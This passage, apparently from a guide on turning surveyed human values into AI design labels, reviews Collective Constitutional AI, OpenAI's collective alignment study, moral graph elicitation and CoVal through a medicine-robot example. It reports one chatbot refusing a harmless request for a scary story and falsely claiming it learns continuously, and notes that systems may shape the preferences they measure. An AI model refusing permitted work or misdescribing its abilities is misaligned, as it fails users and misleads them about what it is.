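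Their third argument is that people sometimes can't weigh two values against each other. They give the example of someone who could stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income in the new country should make moving the better choice, but it may not. A forced choice can't record this, and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish people who can't compare two options from people who are indifferent between them. Some of the reversals in the kidney studies may come from people who couldn't compare the options.

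Defenders of the standard approach can reply that it does include values, as inputs to the number. A conjoint task does something like this when it gives separate weights to delay and to the daughter's access. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this view, but object that it still assumes an exchange rate between any two values and doesn't record why a person accepts that rate. Helpfulness is also harder to enter as an attribute than hours of delay, because measuring it takes most of the judgment the model was supposed to learn.

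Another reply is that the numbers only need to be good enough. The robot has to do something after a missed dose, so its designers will weigh the values whether or not they write the weights down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree. They regard utility functions as useful approximations and would allow systems to learn from rewards in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value for another. They also point to models that give each option a range or several separate scores, which lets a system flag a choice as hard instead of making up an answer.

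A weighted sum seems good enough for deciding how long a medicine reminder should wait before reminding someone again about a painkiller. But when the question is whether a daughter may overrule her father's refusal to take insulin, a weight fitted to survey answers would hide a decision that somebody should make openly. The survey should at least let people answer "I can't choose between these", and the team should count those answers separately from ties.

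*Position* (2026), a paper from a workshop on pluralistic alignment, argues that even coherent and widely accepted preferences often lead societies towards dysfunction. If so, measuring them better wouldn't make them a good target. Delphi's critics made a similar point about majority opinion, and the objection applies equally to values that people state outright.

The system can also change the preferences it is supposed to follow. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that measuring people's satisfaction can't distinguish a system that respects their choices from one that has shaped what they want. A resident who has lived with a nagging robot for six months may choose immediate alerts just to stop the nagging. The team should therefore ask for her choices before the robot arrives and again after she has lived with it, and if they differ, find out what happened in between.

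## Combining the findings into labels for a system

Suppose a survey finds that 71% of care-home residents want the medicine robot to ask them before it tells anyone about a missed dose. It may well be true that the robot should ask first, but the survey alone can't establish this, because it measures what people want rather than what the robot ought to do.

### From what people value to what a system should do

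The philosopher David Hume complained in 1739 that writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. For the robot, the missing step is a premise such as "the robot should do what most residents want in matters like this". Another survey can't supply that premise, because even if 90% of residents agreed that the majority should decide, someone could still ask why the robot should follow the 90%.

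The premise that a system should do what people want is uncontroversial when residents want a quieter beep and the change leaves no one worse off. It becomes contentious when acting on one person's values affects somebody else, or when people want something that may be wrong. Philosophers and developers have four main ways to decide what the system should do in these cases, and each requires different evidence.

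Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that developers should look for principles that "are widely held to be fair", since people will keep disagreeing about which moral theory is true. The process for choosing these principles should give no party an arbitrary advantage. People who lose a vote may still accept the result if they had the same chance as everyone else to influence it. A customer survey doesn't give everyone that chance, because it leaves out people who are affected by the system but aren't customers, such as a customer's roommate. Even a fair vote can still produce a cruel rule. A team that relies on fair procedure has to document whom it invited, how it counted their answers and who could overrule them.

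Under reflective endorsement, an AI system should follow the values people would stand by after learning more and thinking it over. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", from 2004, is an extreme version, in which an AI system works out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". A much more modest version is for a team to show people the consequences of their answers and ask again. A single answer carries little weight under this approach, since people often change their minds on close calls. But somebody has to choose what information people see and decide which changes of mind are improvements.

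Others hold that some acts are wrong whatever people think of them. They might say, for example, that it is wrong to hide a tablet in a resident's yoghurt even if every relative approves. On this view, a team can use surveys and focus groups to find out who gets hurt and how badly, but needs a moral principle to judge whether that harm is acceptable. The team has to argue for that principle and should expect to defend it to people who reject it.

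Finally, rights can limit what any majority may decide. For example, an adult who understands the risks may refuse a painkiller even if 95% of relatives object. One clear case is enough to show that a rule violates a right, so the team should look at the person worst affected rather than the average. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar structure, with hard rules that no user or developer can override and defaults that they can change.

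A team can combine these answers by ruling out options that violate rights, using a fair procedure to choose among the rest, and asking people to reconsider the result. It should record its reason for following a value next to the percentage, because a critic may accept one and reject the other.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) put the idea of a fair procedure into practice by asking 1,002 American adults to help write the principles for a chatbot. The team came from Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. Their sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. But it included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted poor submissions.

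Participants used Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also dropped requests they thought a constitution couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

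Polis groups people by how they vote, and here it found two groups. The researchers then scored each statement *s* by multiplying the shares of each group *g* that agreed with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This score, called group-aware consensus, is meant to prevent a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose one group makes up four fifths of participants, and 95% of its members agree with a statement, but only 30% of the other participants do. Overall agreement is 82%, but the score is 0.29.

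The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. A statement reaches that score if 85% of each group agrees, and can't reach it if agreement in either group is below 72%. They chose the cut-off so that the public list would contain 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution, which made the two lists easier to compare. The cut-off wasn't based on how much agreement a principle needs. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close to the cut-off. Statements had at most about 139 votes each on average. Even if these were split evenly between the groups, a score near the cut-off would be uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so chance may have decided whether quite a few statements were kept.

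One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were excluded because the groups disagreed. The method worked as intended, but it left out a conflict on which a designer would want guidance. The final list of 75 principles has the same gap. One principle favours the response that "most respects human autonomy", while another favours the response least likely to let someone come to harm "through inaction". After a missed dose, these two can favour different responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

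They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine |

An Elo rating turns wins and losses into a score, as in chess. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so raters found the model with Anthropic's constitution very slightly more harmless. The public model's lower bias is a more useful result. Its bias about disability fell the most, and the researchers suggest this may be due to a principle about accessibility for disabled people.

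The public model's answers to opinion polls were also two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. This is consistent with the participants' request for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares their politics.

Some answers suggest that people can agree to a principle without wanting its results. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model apologised and declined, in line with a principle favouring the "least scary" response. When asked whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to improve continuously. That fits a principle about learning from mistakes, but it's misleading, since a chatbot doesn't retrain itself between conversations. Huang and colleagues picked these examples to bring out differences, so the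 examples don't show how common such answers are. The researchers recommend showing future participants examples of model behaviour before they vote.

They also had no direct measure of whether the model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

### Ranking answers against the Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge particular answers and inferred rules from their responses. The participants were about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, about a third of them living in the United States. Each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI had used a model to write three of the answers so that they reflected different opinions, and took the fourth from GPT-4o.

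OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'. The participants didn't comment on the Spec itself. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, with high agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

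The 80% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If it is based on pairs of answers, guessing would already give 50%. It would also help to know how often two participants agree. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, so it might have matched people fairly well without the Spec. Rerunning the model without the Spec, or with an altered one, would show how much the Spec contributed.

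OpenAI turned disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. The automated method can handle far more responses, but it missed things the researcher noticed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent.

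Staff then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October explicitly allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", such as a persuasive speech for a candidate. Participants had also favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults and political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI adopted neither change. The October version still restricts erotica to specific circumstances and bars messages designed to manipulate the politics of a particular person or demographic group.

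OpenAI has a good argument for caution about tailored political content. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt sees one letter to one voter, and has no reason to think about millions of letters that each exploit the reader's fears. But a company could use an argument like this to dismiss almost any inconvenient result, so it should publish its evidence for the risk with each proposal it rejects and ask participants whether that evidence changes their minds.

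OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to participants, and lists this among the study's limits. It also acknowledges that it chose the prompts, that the sample was small for a worldwide product, and that people judged each issue without weighing one principle against another. The many automated steps may also make the process seem less legitimate, because people find them hard to follow. Showing participants a dozen draft rules would have been an inexpensive way to address at least the first of these problems.

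### Moral graph elicitation

Both of these projects counted votes or rankings. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) aims to find values that people come to see as wiser than their own, which is a form of reflective endorsement.

In this method, a value is a criterion people use in choosing that isn't just a means to something else. If you're choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend, wanting a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects a value, because it shows what you care about. Wanting a place that is open doesn't, because that is only a means to meeting there.

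A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer one of three questions. These concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. If a participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to. It summarised each interview on a "values card", with a title and a short list of things to attend to. These cards are a good way to separate different meanings of a word like "truthfulness", which can mean admitting the limits of your evidence or watching for ways that a listener might misunderstand you.

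The participants then judged which values were wiser than others. One value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, perhaps because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, such as a parent who stops trying to instil discipline and tries to spark curiosity. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

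To find the leading values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. In its standard form, the score of a value *v* is

$$r(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{u \to v}\frac{r(u)}{k(u)}$$

*N* is the number of values, *k*(*u*) is the number of arrows that leave value *u*, and *d* is usually 0.85. A value with no outgoing arrows shares its score equally among all *N* values. Suppose people judge that "find out why the resident skipped the tablet" is wiser than "make sure the resident takes it", and that "help the resident make an informed choice" is wiser still. The last two values have one incoming arrow each, so counting incoming arrows would rank them equally. PageRank gives the three values 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47, from least to most wise, because support for the middle value also counts towards the one above it. This assumes that people who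 approve of each step would also approve of going from the first value to the last, which they may not.

Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a way to give weight to experience without appointing experts. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it concerns one value from about 13 conversations.

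Participants liked the process. When they saw their value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. People approved of cards written for a different question about as often as those written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that people approve of pleasant-sounding cards whatever the question.

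The stories are the biggest problem. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a good story can do that for almost any change. The researchers acknowledge that the model could sway people. A simple test would be to give half the participants the reverse story, in which the parent gives up on curiosity and discovers discipline. If those participants also approve of the change, the arrows mainly reflect the storytelling.

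The one interview that the researchers reproduce in full also shows a problem with the cards. A Christian woman began by calling abortion murder, and the chatbot gave her a card about helping users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage people to follow other religions. The chatbot told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", although the project was meant to produce a target for a model that anyone might use. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting it. The card she saw doesn't include that condition, and her objection should have been recorded with it.

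### Minorities and the last word

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's exercise | Moral graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | General statements | Answers to particular prompts | Values, and stories about changing them |
| How a minority can influence the result | By forming an opinion group that rejects a statement | By giving reasons that persuade the reviewers | By contributing a value that most people judge wiser |
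| What happens to unresolved conflicts | The principles are missing, or conflict with no ranking | Mostly left for later work | No recommendation between the values |
| Who has the last word | The researchers who edit the list and train the model | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Participants' votes, within limits set by the researchers |

Group-aware consensus protects a minority only if its members vote alike on many statements. Suppose 10% of each group are blind and all of them reject a statement that everyone else supports. Each group's agreement is then 90%, the score is 0.81, and the statement goes into the constitution. The agreement required also rises with the number of groups. If Polis had found four groups, a statement would have needed about 92% agreement in each to pass, compared with 85% for two groups.

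A moral graph can give more weight to the values of a small group with relevant experience, but only if the majority recognises those values as wiser. A value that conflicts with most people's may rank low, as happened to the woman in the interview. Klingefjord and colleagues also say their method cannot resolve conflicts that are really about power, where one side wins what the other loses. A dispute between a resident and a daughter over who controls the dose log might be one of these.

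OpenAI's participants had the least control over the result, but theirs was the only one of the three exercises that led directly to changes in the rules for a widely used product. Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from different departments approve them. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will still need such decisions because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values, and I would add that it doesn't determine whose employees should make them.

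### A record for each label

Whichever procedure a team uses, it should record enough for someone else to check the label. The record should include the label's definition and context, the sources, the population they cover, the date, the strength of the evidence and any dissent. It should also give the reason for following the value and the rule the team derived from it.

A label's definition needs examples, as in a codebook. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who work out what a rule means by applying it to varied cases. When earlier cases support more than one reading, judges must choose by considering things like justice or policy. If a team stores its decided cases with a label such as "autonomy", the next designer can see how the team applied it.

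Suppose the team building the medicine reminder has collected this invented evidence:

| Source | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Carers' forum, 310 authors | 46% mention safety; 9% mention the parent's wish to decide | Adult children wrote most of the posts |
| Three focus groups, 15 residents | Most care about "being asked first"; two want automatic alerts because they forget | All live in the same care home |
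| Survey, 240 residents and 150 relatives | 71% of residents and 38% of relatives want the robot to ask before it reports a missed painkiller | Residents with advanced dementia couldn't take part |
| Choice task, 60 residents | 58% prefer a second reminder to an alert that would bring help four hours sooner | Small sample, and some people changed their answers |

The team shouldn't average these percentages, because they measure different things. The forum and survey results differ mainly because they come from different people. The gap between 71% and 58% is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, because the choice task had only 60 people and its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. But residents in the task also saw that being asked would mean waiting longer for help, and some may have cared less about being asked for that reason. The team could find out by adding the four-hour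 delay to the survey question for a random half of a new sample.

Until then, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Autonomy |
| Definition | The resident decides what happens after a missed dose, and the robot asks before it tells anyone |
| Context | Low-risk medicine, for adults who understand what skipping it means; excludes insulin |
| Source | Focus groups for the definition; survey and choice task for the default; forum for relatives' objections |
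| Population | Residents of six care homes in one country, without advanced dementia |
| Date | March to June 2026 |
| Strength of evidence | Strong that residents care about it; moderate for the definition; weak for its weight against faster help |
| Dissent | 29% of residents and 62% of relatives did not favour asking first; two residents want automatic alerts |
| Reason to follow it | An adult may refuse treatment and has a say in who hears about it |
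| Rule | Remind once more, then ask; any resident can choose automatic alerts instead |

The strength of evidence has three separate grades because a team can be sure that people care about a value but know little about how they rank it. A single grade of "moderate" would hide that difference.

The team follows the value because of a right, and uses the 71% survey result only to choose the default. If 71% of residents had wanted automatic alerts, the team could have made alerts the default, but each resident would still have been able to turn them off. The two forgetful residents who dissented are too few to change the default but enough to justify a setting.

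### Fresh participants, new cases and a review date

People who helped write a label are poorly placed to test it, because they already know what the team meant. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, ran a more careful test with data from OpenAI's exercise. Participants had written and rated criteria for good answers to each prompt, such as citing evidence from real trials of a universal basic income. The researchers used these criteria to score new answers to 140 of the prompts. They then asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries to rank the answers.

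In both groups, people preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were better at predicting the combined ranking of everyone who judged a prompt, with about 75% of pairs correct. Criteria can therefore predict the combined preferences of many people fairly well even when they predict one person's preferences only weakly.

A short version, with at most four compatible criteria for most prompts, did as well as the full list. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. A label can therefore pass this test even after the team has deleted all the dissent, which is another reason to keep dissent in the record.

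The new participants saw new answers to old prompts, so a team also needs cases that nobody used when writing the label. For the medicine reminder, it could set aside 12 cases at the start, including one where a resident skips a sleeping pill because her grandson is visiting and one where a resident says he has taken a tablet that is still in the box. Thirty residents who haven't taken part before would then decide what the robot should do in each case, while two designers who didn't write the label use the record to predict what most of the residents will say.

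If the designers get 10 of the 12 cases right, but "always ask first" would have got 9 right, the rest of the record has added very little. The cases the designers got wrong are the most useful, because they show where the definition or the context needs work. The team should also show the residents the final rule and its drawbacks, including the possible four-hour wait, and ask whether they would accept it for themselves and for a neighbour who disagrees.

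A team can write a good label and still build a robot that doesn't follow it, so the team should also test the robot itself by running all 12 cases on it and checking the message log for alerts that the resident didn't approve.

Every label should have a review date, because products and people change. OpenAI revises its Model Spec in response to complaints, new products and changes in policy, and usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. A care robot's labels probably don't need to change as often. A yearly review would be reasonable, with an earlier one if the robot starts to handle a new kind of medicine, moves to homes with different residents, or harms someone. The record should name the person responsible for the review, who needs authority to change the rule. If the date passes without a review, the team shouldn't copy the label into another product.
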